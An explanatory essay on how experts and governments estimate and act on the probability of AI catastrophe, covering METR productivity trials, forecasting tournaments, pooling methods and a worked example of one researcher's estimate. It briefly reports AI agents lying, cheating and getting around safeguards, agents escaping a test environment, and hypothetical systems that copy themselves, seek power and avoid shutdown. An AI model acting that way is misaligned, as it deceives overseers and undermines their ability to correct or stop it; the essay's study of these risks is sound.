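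Warnings that go beyond the evidence can also discredit the people who give them. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible voices became prominent and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a political backlash inevitable.

### Arrhenius was early and mostly right

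Cotra's example of a correct early warning comes from the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, who estimated in 1896 how much warming carbon dioxide from human activity would cause. She dates the scientific consensus to about eighty years later. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the research for governments, published its first report in 1990, 94 years after Arrhenius's estimate.

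Her essay's only source for this history is ChatGPT, but the dates are reasonable. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the meteorologist Jule Charney, estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Arrhenius had correctly predicted warming, but his figure of 5 to 6°C was above the panel's range.

An ideal reasoner in 1896 would have taken seriously Arrhenius's calculation that more carbon dioxide would warm the Earth. It followed from known physics, although nobody had yet shown that carbon dioxide was building up in the air. But we remember Arrhenius because he turned out to be right. To know whether governments should have listened to scientists like him, we would also need to count the speculative warnings of his time that came to nothing. His contemporaries could not yet tell which warnings those were.

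For much of that period, waiting also did fairly little harm, because emissions were far lower than they later became. AI may not allow as much time. Under Chan and colleagues' central estimates, an intelligence explosion could be well under way within a year and a half. A standard of proof that takes decades to meet would then be useless for deciding what to do, even if it eventually produced the right answer.

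### The METR trials

Cotra's evidence that AI is already outpacing research comes from METR, the nonprofit where she works, which measures what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe its first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 software developers, who submitted tasks from mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

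Before the tasks, the developers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. A survey of the developers would have got even the direction of the effect wrong, so the stricter method was worth the trouble in this case.

One trial can still mislead people who generalise from it. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024, *How much does AI impact development speed?*) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI cut the time it took by about 21%, with a large confidence interval. METR (2025) found a slowdown, but the two studies used different tools, tasks and developers, so both results could be correct. Paradis and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to other tools or later dates. METR likewise worried that people would take its result as proof that AI tools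 were not useful in general. It had recently found that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) reported the results in February but called them an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping.

| | First trial | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Start of data collection | February 2025 | August 2025 |
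| Developers | 16 | 57 (10 returning, 47 new) |
| Tasks | 246 | more than 800 |
| Hourly pay | $150 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning: −18% (−38% to +9%); new: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals. Both intervals from the follow-up include zero, so its results would have been compatible with AI making no difference even without other problems.

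The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

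Suppose AI saves a developer 5% of her time on 70 of 100 equally long tasks and 60% on the other 30. It saves her 21.5% overall, but if she submits only the first 70, the trial will measure a saving of 5%. For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the benefit to these developers, although such selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks.

Cotra says the experiment broke down because participants were afraid of having to work without AI. METR gives this as the main reason but also blames its cut to participants' pay, which Cotra's essay doesn't mention. The developers' reluctance is only weak evidence that the tools had improved, because participants in the first trial also believed that AI was speeding them up, and they were wrong. If, for example, 60% of developers would refuse to work without a tool that greatly helps them, and 40% would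 refuse to work without one that only seems to help, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of just 1.5.

METR could run shorter, better-paid experiments or give everyone fixed tasks. It could also assign some developers to always use AI and others to never use it, but that would give people even more reason to drop out. Better designs are possible, but each takes time, and the tools will have changed again before the results arrive.

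The same thing has happened to another of METR's measures, the length of programming task that an AI can complete half the time. In her forecasts for 2026 on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra noted that the longest reported value was 4 hours and 49 minutes. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, and she said METR would need new tasks to measure that accurately. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

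### Could a consensus form in time?

Cotra does not expect the evidence about AI risk to ever become as strong as the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. But she thinks scientists could still agree on enough to support serious technical standards. The fast pace of AI development might even help, because each new system gives them more to study.

People used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run without supervision, and companies have now done all three. Researchers also have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating or getting around safeguards to complete a task. These facts make it harder to deny that AI systems can misbehave. They provide much less evidence about whether people would fail to regain control, or whether such a failure would kill everyone.

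Cotra also expects scientists to learn from whose predictions come true. She checked her own forecasts for 2025 and found that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. But she had predicted combined annualised revenue of about $17 billion for the leading AI companies, and the survey's organisers recorded $30.5 billion. For 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research at the leading company, and a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of some population of AI systems. The first forecast could help show whether she expects too much of AI, but the second is nearly useless for this because almost everyone expected 2026 to end without such a loss of control.

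### Must a government be able to justify its probabilities?

Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger of AI, but she is more sympathetic than most people worried about AI to their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. The essay argues that forecasts of rare events are hard to score, and it also makes a political argument that would apply even if some forecaster happened to be right.

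The argument starts from the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability must therefore be able to explain that probability to the people who lose out. If it stops companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify, it owes an explanation to everyone who would have benefited from them, and saying that an expert put the risk at 10% is not enough. Narayanan and Kapoor, like Feyerabend, don't think citizens must accept a restriction just because experts recommend it.

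In "AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments could justify a probability for an asteroid strike. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones occur. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has comparable data or an accepted theory for AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. The participants' written explanations contained a lot of speculation and no models that a government could show to the public.

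Narayanan and Kapoor would let companies and private individuals use such forecasts as they please. They also want governments to prepare for a range of possible risks, with policies that help even if the danger from AI is negligible. They mainly look for reasons why forecasts might be too high, because people use high forecasts to argue for restrictions. If someone used low forecasts to justify limiting people's freedom, they would want those examined just as closely.

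#### Replies from forecasters

Professional forecasters object that everyone makes claims about the future, and that avoiding numbers only makes those claims vaguer. "Negligible", for example, could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves clearer when they use a number. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which implies a limit of roughly 0.015%.

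Numbers also make inconsistent beliefs easier to spot. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. By the laws of probability, seeing that attack can raise her estimate of extinction to at most one in 10,000. If she thinks the attack would raise it to one in a thousand, at least one of her numbers has to change. For a worried person who gives extinction 10% and the attack 80%, the limit is 12.5%, because his 10% estimate already largely takes the attack into account.

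Forecasts can also summarise confusing news. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They gave 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while some newspapers were still predicting no invasion. The invasion began on 24 February. This is good evidence that numerical forecasts can help a government follow a crisis. It is weak evidence that they can help with extinction from AI, because the forecasters on Ukraine had troop movements and many earlier wars to reason from.

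None of these points fully answers the political argument. A government may find a number useful in its own planning and still be unable to justify that number to a company it wants to restrict.

#### Doing nothing also needs a justification

Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader liked the idea of policies that help even if the danger is negligible, but thought they should also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor had promised to defend their claim about restrictions in a later essay. Until someone defends it, the claim is as speculative as the forecasts they criticise.

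They could answer that leaving people alone doesn't depend on any estimate, because freedom is the default in a liberal state. That is convincing when people endanger only themselves, but less so when a company builds a system that might kill people who never agreed to the risk. The state must then either limit the company's freedom or leave everyone else exposed, and reasonable people could object to both.

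The political argument is strongest against restrictions that heavily burden a few people, and much weaker against the reporting rules that Chan and colleagues want governments to consider. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a forecast needs less justification when the policy it supports has lower stakes.

### How the stakes change the evidence needed

Like Brown, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the evidence a scientist should require depends on how bad an error would be. For example, we want much stronger evidence that a medicine doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction.

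Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that it also affects how scientists record their data. Pathologists who examined the same rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, disagreed about how many had tumours. Counting doubtful cases as tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous than leaving them out. AI researchers face similar choices, for example when they decide whether a model that gave a false answer was lying or confused.

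The effect of the stakes on a decision is easy to calculate. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, which is what a government loses by acting when there is no danger. Let M be the cost of a missed danger, which is the additional loss if it fails to act when the danger is real. With a probability of danger p, acting is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, so the threshold for action is

p = F/(F + M)

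| Cost of a missed danger compared with a false alarm | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| The same | 50% |
| 9 times as high | 10% |
| 99 times as high | 1% |
| 999 times as high | 0.1% |

A government that thinks a disaster has a 3% chance of happening should do nothing in the first two cases and act in the last two, even though its credence is the same in all four. Similarly, a family may insure an expensive house but not a cheap shed, without thinking that the house's higher value makes it more likely to burn down.

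The table also shows that the choice of forecast matters only at some thresholds. At a threshold of 1%, a government that followed the AI experts' median from the 2022 tournament (3%) would act, and one that followed the superforecasters' (0.38%) would not. At 0.1% both estimates would justify action, and at 10% neither would.

A government also has to estimate how well its policy would work. If a missed danger is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm but the policy would prevent only a tenth of that harm, M falls from 99 to 9.9 and the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would increase the danger, no probability of disaster is high enough to justify them.

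Extremely high stakes make the calculation less useful. Some people count human extinction as the loss of all future generations, which makes M so large that almost any probability would justify action. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. A government that reasoned this way would have to act on every remote danger to humanity, including dangers whose remedies conflict. It would also rely most on very small probabilities, which are the hardest to estimate.

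Stakes also affect how readers should interpret experts' warnings. One scientist might sign a public statement if she thinks the chance of extinction is at least 1%, while another might sign only if he thinks extinction is more likely than not. Their signatures don't reveal these different thresholds, so a reader who takes both to mean that extinction is likely would mistake the first scientist's caution for a forecast.

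An expert and a government can also count the stakes twice if each adjusts for them. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.5%, but an expert reports 2% because she thinks underestimating the danger would be worse than overestimating it. If the government then sets its threshold for acting at 1% because missing a danger would be so harmful, it will act even though the probability supported by the evidence is below that threshold. Experts can avoid this by reporting the probability they believe and explaining separately why a small probability might be enough to act on.

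### Reporting a disagreement without settling it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* tries to give governments a shared account of the evidence without recommending particular policies. More than 100 experts contributed to it, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work or do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

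The report says that current systems lack the abilities they would need to escape human control permanently, although they are getting better at some of them, such as working without supervision. It also says that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. It doesn't average their opinions into an official probability or adopt its chair's more alarmed view.

This approach suits a subject on which governments start with very different beliefs. Sceptical and worried officials can both defer to the report's findings about current systems without first accepting each other's view of the future. But the report gives no probability of catastrophe, so an official who wants to compare that probability with a threshold for action has to form her own estimate.

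## Methods for setting one's own degree of belief

An official might ask Ruth, a researcher in AI policy, how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. Ruth knows the main arguments but has no record of forecasting such events, and neither does anyone else. On the arguments alone, she would say 10%. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median forecast was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Ruth has to choose a number and be able to explain how she got it.

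### Recording an independent impression

Ruth's 10% is her independent impression, meaning what she would believe if she set aside other people's opinions. Her all-things-considered belief takes those opinions into account, and she should act on this one. The two can differ widely without contradicting each other, because Ruth may find the case for 10% convincing and also think that people who find such cases convincing are often wrong.

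*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes Nick Bostrom's point that any analysis of a risk may contain a mistake, and that a final probability has to allow for this. Suppose a calculation puts the risk of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is badly flawed and the true risk is 1%. The final probability is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

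Acting on an impression alone is most dangerous when several people can each act without the others' consent. If ten laboratories each estimate the danger of a new experiment, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead, and the lowest of ten estimates is probably too low. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* argues that sufficiently rational agents can correct for this without talking to each other. Careful bidders at an auction similarly lower their bids because the winner is often whoever most overestimated the prize.

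Ruth should write down her 10% before she looks up anyone else's figure. Her estimate still won't be fully independent, because other people's recommendations influenced what she read, and she may half remember a survey in which the median researcher also said 10%. If she has already seen a figure, she can at least record it. She can also estimate again a month later without looking at her first answer. If she then says 4%, the arguments alone leave her estimate quite uncertain.

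Keeping the two beliefs apart mainly helps people who later want to combine Ruth's judgement with others'. It does little to make her own forecast more accurate.

### Splitting the forecast into steps

Ruth reached 10% by considering the whole question at once. She can check it by estimating each step on the way to extinction and multiplying the results. Hadshar lists the probabilities that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave for four steps by 2070, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened:

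- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan and understand their strategic position (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, perhaps over a trillion dollars' worth (65%).

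The product is about 14%. Carlsmith put the worst outcome at 5%, so he must have thought damage on this scale had a little over a one-in-three chance of leading to it.

A forum post, *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, suggests borrowing the structure of someone else's model and putting your own probabilities into it, because correcting a flawed model is easier than building a new one. Ruth tries this with 2100 as the end date. She gives the four steps 80%, 90%, 40% and 60%, and puts the chance that the damage would end in extinction at 30%. The product is about 5%, half her original estimate.

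She then notices that Carlsmith's steps cover only AI systems that seek power themselves and leave out other routes, such as a person using AI to design a deadly virus. If she gives all these other routes a combined chance of 5%, her total returns to about 10%. She should be wary of this return to her first answer, because she looked for missing routes only after the product came out too low.

Multiplying the probabilities of several steps can also give the wrong answer when the steps share a cause. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each of four steps towards disaster has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Considered alone, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying these gives 13%. The correct answer is 33%, because if the first step happens, AI is probably hard to control, so the later steps become more likely. The chances of each step,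 given that the earlier ones have happened, are 60%, 75%, 84% and 88%, and these are the numbers to multiply.

Small errors also compound quickly. If each of Carlsmith's four figures were ten percentage points higher, their product would be 25%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 6%. Someone who is reluctant to give any step more than 80% will also get at most 41% with four steps and 11% with ten, so she can make almost any disaster look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Listing more and more separate routes to disaster makes it look more likely.

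Despite these problems, the steps show Ruth where she disagrees with Carlsmith, which a single figure of 10% would have hidden. They agree on how hard AI will be to control, and differ more on whether anyone will be able to build such systems.

### Scoring forecasters against each other

Before Ruth counts the groups' figures, she needs to know what the forecasters had an incentive to predict. The organisers of the 2022 tournament scored the long-range forecasts with a method that Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) describe in *Reciprocal Scoring*. Under this method, the organiser splits forecasters with strong records into two teams and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth does best by reporting her own best estimate. *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the accurate answer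 a stable Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without communicating.

Other answers can be stable too. In an example by Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie win a prize if they all give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Whichever answer they share, none of them gains by changing it alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and the prize is worth the effort, they have to do it too.

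The method also gives forecasters a reason to ignore information that the other team lacks. To counter this, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If the other team has 50 members and each has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is a 0.5% chance that all of them will miss it.

An experiment in June 2021 compared two ways of rewarding forecasters. The 1,284 participants forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as vaccinations, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on what actually happened, another competed for prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery. On the main measure, the two competing groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which took account of the full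 spread of each forecast, the group that predicted the panel did slightly worse than the group that predicted events.

This is good evidence that people who try to predict other forecasters' answers can still make accurate forecasts, but only under favourable conditions. The superforecasters on the panel were themselves competing for a prize for predicting real events, whereas nobody on either team can win such a prize for predicting extinction. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters estimated how 13 policies or combinations of policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. Their answers converged and seem sensible in hindsight, but nobody can count the deaths that would have occurred under a policy the government didn't adopt.

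Narayanan and Kapoor also object, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that forecasters in a later tournament may start from the earlier tournament's published medians and make only small changes. If Ruth took part and expected the other team's median to be 1%, she would earn more by saying 1% than by saying 10%. If everyone did the same, the forecasts would move closer together even though no one had learned anything about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the method works only if more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which they doubt in this case.

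The 2022 tournament partly avoided the problem by asking people separately for their own forecasts and for predictions of others' forecasts. Among those who best predicted others, superforecasters put extinction from AI at 0.088% and AI experts put it at 0.24%. If people who are better at predicting others are also better at predicting events, Ruth should use these lower figures. But the 0.24% comes from only five experts. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters, who are a small group and often discuss forecasts. Ruth therefore keeps 3% and 0.38%.

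### Pooling the estimates

Ruth now has three numbers, 10%, 3% and 0.38%. She first checks that they answer the same question, since some forecasters count the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. The plain average of the three is about 4.5%. To find the geometric mean of the odds, she converts each probability *p* into odds of *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the three results and takes the cube root:

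(0.111 × 0.0309 × 0.00381)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0236

Converted back into a probability, this is about 2.3%, roughly half the plain average.

The plain average is correct when each number is right in a different possible case and Ruth doesn't know which case is true. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have either of two illnesses, one of which kills 40% of patients and the other 1%. The patient's risk of dying is 20.5%, because about 205 out of 1,000 such patients would die. The geometric mean of the odds would give 7.6%, which is far too low.

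Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean when they combine the judgements of people who are about equally good. If one person says one in 100 and another says one in 10,000, the plain average is about 0.5%, almost the same as if the second person had said zero. The geometric mean is about 0.1%, which reflects both estimates. It also gives the same result whether a forecaster updates the estimates on new evidence before or after pooling them, while the plain average may not.

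But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, the geometric mean would fall to 0.15%, while the plain average would still be 4.3%. If they had said zero, the geometric mean would be zero regardless of the other forecasts. This is a serious weakness because people find it hard to state such small probabilities reliably.

Both rules also assume that the estimates are based on much the same evidence. When people have separate evidence pointing the same way, the right estimate can be higher than any of theirs. Ruth and the two groups have mostly considered the same public arguments, so she can reasonably choose a figure between those of the two groups.

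Ruth must also decide how much weight to give each number. Equal weights would count her own estimate as much as that of 88 superforecasters or 29 AI experts. This is less arrogant than it sounds, because members of a group share many of their mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, each group is worth only about two independent people, so Ruth could count her own estimate once and each group's twice.

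| Weights | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| Ruth half, each group a quarter | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| AI experts half, Ruth and superforecasters a quarter each | 4.1% | 2.5% |
| Ruth one fifth, each group two fifths | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| The two groups only | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The highest result is more than five times the lowest, and more than three times the lowest result that includes Ruth's own opinion. Ruth has no scores for judging which row is best. She chooses equal weights and the geometric mean because she sees the three numbers as different readings of the same arguments, and she takes 2.3% as her working figure. She should choose the weights and the type of mean before she sees which result suits her.

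### Debating the other side

Ruth might prefer to settle the disagreement by argument instead of averaging the opposing forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with other people in April and May 2023, and published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other members of the effective altruism movement.

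For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. They also looked for cruxes, which are events that would change people's minds if they happened by a set date, usually 2030. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

At the start of the debate, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Existential catastrophe included extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end, the sceptics' median had risen to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen to 20%. The debate contributed little to these small changes. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

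The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. Different expectations about the next few years also explained little of it. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could do things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents, which was 22.7 percentage points, by only 1.2 points.

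Much of the dispute was about timing. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that at least one of several terrible outcomes, including extinction and the loss of half the population, would happen within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The groups also started from different views of history. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group focused on how humans had wiped out large mammals on most continents.

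Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the study, says in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he sees no evidence that the participants would have agreed if they had spent 1,000 hours on the subject. The study can't rule this out, because no participant spent that long. The participants were also chosen because they disagreed strongly, and people with less extreme views might be easier to persuade.

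Scientists who design experiments with their opponents don't often settle their disputes completely either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed people who had done this. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that each theory had evolved a little. These scientists had new data to argue about, unlike the debaters, who had almost none.

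Ruth can use the study on her own by writing down her probabilities for 2050, 2100 and the next thousand years. If hers differ from the sceptics' mainly in the early decades, evidence about the speed of AI progress should matter most to her. The study also weakens her reason for preferring the geometric mean. If the groups hold competing views of how the world works, their estimates are more like the death rates of two different illnesses than two readings of the same argument. Ruth therefore reports the plain average of 4.5% alongside her 2.3%.

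### Finding early indicators

Ruth also needs to know what should change her mind. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) describe a way to find useful indicators. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 and then named events that would change it substantially. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance, but that chance could depend on an earlier event, so the answers formed a branching tree.

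The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and what they would believe about extinction if the event did or did not happen. From these estimates, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from its answer.

An alarming event can still have a low value of information if it is very unlikely. In the 2023 debate, for example, the sceptics gave about a 1% chance that testers would find an AI system able to copy itself, acquire resources and evade deactivation. According to Rodriguez and Harris, such a finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate of the danger from 0.1% to 1%. The much more likely result, that testers found no such system, would have lowered it only to about 0.09%.

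McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The improvement is large, but the starting value was close to zero. The researchers expressed each question's value as a percentage of the maximum possible. The best popular question reached 0.28%. The best new question for 2030, about AI systems depriving many people of things such as votes, assets or free movement, reached 3.55%. The best question overall, about AI causing deaths on a large scale by 2050, reached 6.34%. Only eight people rated the questions, often quickly and with very small probabilities. They also had to predict how much they would change their minds, and those predictions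 may be wrong. More data may come from Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), which lets anyone forecast extinction from AI together with four of the most informative indicators.

The specialists also tended to value questions about whether anyone had succeeded in giving AI systems safe goals, while the superforecasters cared more about questions of concrete harm. A result that would reassure or alarm one group may not affect the other, so Ruth has to ask how each result would change her own belief.

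She chooses the crux of whether, by the end of 2030, testers will report an AI system that can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She thinks the chance of such a report is 60% if AI is going to cause extinction by 2100, and 20% if it isn't. A report would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 60/20 = 3, and the absence of one would have a ratio of 40/80 = 0.5.

| | Odds | Probability of extinction |
|---|---|---|
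| Now | 0.0236 | 2.3% |
| If testers report such a system | 0.0236 × 3 = 0.0707 | 6.6% |
| If they don't | 0.0236 × 0.5 = 0.0118 | 1.2% |

Ruth writes down in advance that her estimate will be 6.6% if a report comes and 1.2% if it doesn't. Otherwise, she might treat a report as proof of danger but dismiss the absence of one. She can also check that these figures are consistent with her current estimate of 2.3%. She puts the chance of a report at about 21%, and 21% of 6.6% plus 79% of 1.2% is about 2.3%. If she expected her estimate to rise whether or not a report came, her current estimate would be too low.

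She has to define the event just as carefully. If she had written only "an AI escapes", she would now be arguing about whether the OpenAI agents that got out of a test environment in July 2026 counted. She should specify which abilities a system must show, who must confirm them, and whether the system may have human help.

Her likelihood ratio may still be too high. Measured by the expected improvement in her logarithmic score, her indicator is worth about 8% as much as knowing the answer about extinction. That is more than any question McCaslin and colleagues compared, so she has probably exaggerated the difference between 60% and 20%. If testers would report such a system 40% of the time even without a real danger, a report would raise her probability only to 3.4%, and its absence would lower it to 1.5%.

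One way to learn more is to follow several indicators. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* quotes Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock's advice to develop clusters of questions that show early which of several futures is coming. If Ruth had three independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and all three appeared, her probability would rise from 2.3% to 39%. But if the same advance in AI caused all three, her probability should end up much closer to 6.6%, the result of a single indicator. The Forecasting Research Institute says it doesn't know how strongly its cruxes are correlated.

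### Giving a range instead of a point

A single figure of 2.3% looks more exact than it is. Ruth could tell the official that her probability is about 2%, and that other reasonable weights and pooling rules give values from 1% to 6%. This range shows how much the answer depends on her choices. It is not like the margin of error in an opinion poll, and the true risk could lie outside it because all three original numbers could be wrong.

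A range can still be enough for a decision. The weights and the pooling rule can affect the decision only if the official's threshold for action lies between about 1% and 6%, so Ruth can save a lot of effort by asking about the threshold first.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, gives a different reason for reporting more than one number. He imagines a six-sided die of which we have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Someone judging by those three sides would put the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But only one of the six sides is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls Belief is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance.

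Lohn wants experts to give three numbers that add up to 1, for their certainty that a catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. Two experts could both answer 25% in a survey, one with a split of 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and the other with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. The survey answers would be the same even though the first expert claims to know a great deal and the second almost nothing.

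Ruth could apply this to her own figure. If she thinks 90% of her uncertainty is plain ignorance, her 2.3% becomes a Belief of 0.23% and a Plausibility of about 90%. Seeing both numbers, the official would be less likely to mistake 2.3% for a measurement. The gap between them is also a good reason to fund more research. But Ruth has no method for deciding whether her ignorance is 90% or 50%. The official also can't compare such a wide gap with a threshold, and will eventually need a single probability.

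A simpler way to show how firm an estimate is would be to say what could change it. Two people may both estimate 2.3%, but one may expect to be at 1.2% or 6.6% by the end of 2030, while the other expects to stay within a tenth of a point of 2.3%. Ruth's indicator already provides this information.

### Reporting without passing on borrowed opinions

Ruth's colleague Tom wants to combine her judgement with those of the same two groups, giving each source a third of the weight. If she tells him only her pooled figure of 2.3%, he will take the geometric mean of 2.3%, 3% and 0.38% and get 1.4%. But two thirds of the weight in Ruth's figure already comes from the groups, so her own judgement ends up with one ninth of the weight and each group with four ninths. If ten researchers all pooled their impressions with the same two medians, a survey of their pooled figures would show far more agreement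 than a survey of their original impressions.

Ruth can prevent this with a short note:

- On the arguments alone, I would say 10%. I wrote this down before looking up other estimates.
- I then counted two medians from the 2022 tournament, 3% from AI experts and 0.38% from superforecasters.
- With equal weights, the geometric mean of the odds is 2.3%, which is my working figure. The plain average is 4.5%, and other weights give between 1% and 6%.
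- If testers report by the end of 2030 that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, I will multiply my odds by 3. If they don't, I will halve them.

Tom should put the 10% into his own calculation and leave the 2.3% out. The official, who doesn't intend to pool anything, can use the 2.3%.

If the testers' report appears, Ruth should say that her new figure of 6.6% comes from it. Tom will have read the report too, and if he updates on both the report and Ruth's increased worry, he will count the same evidence twice.
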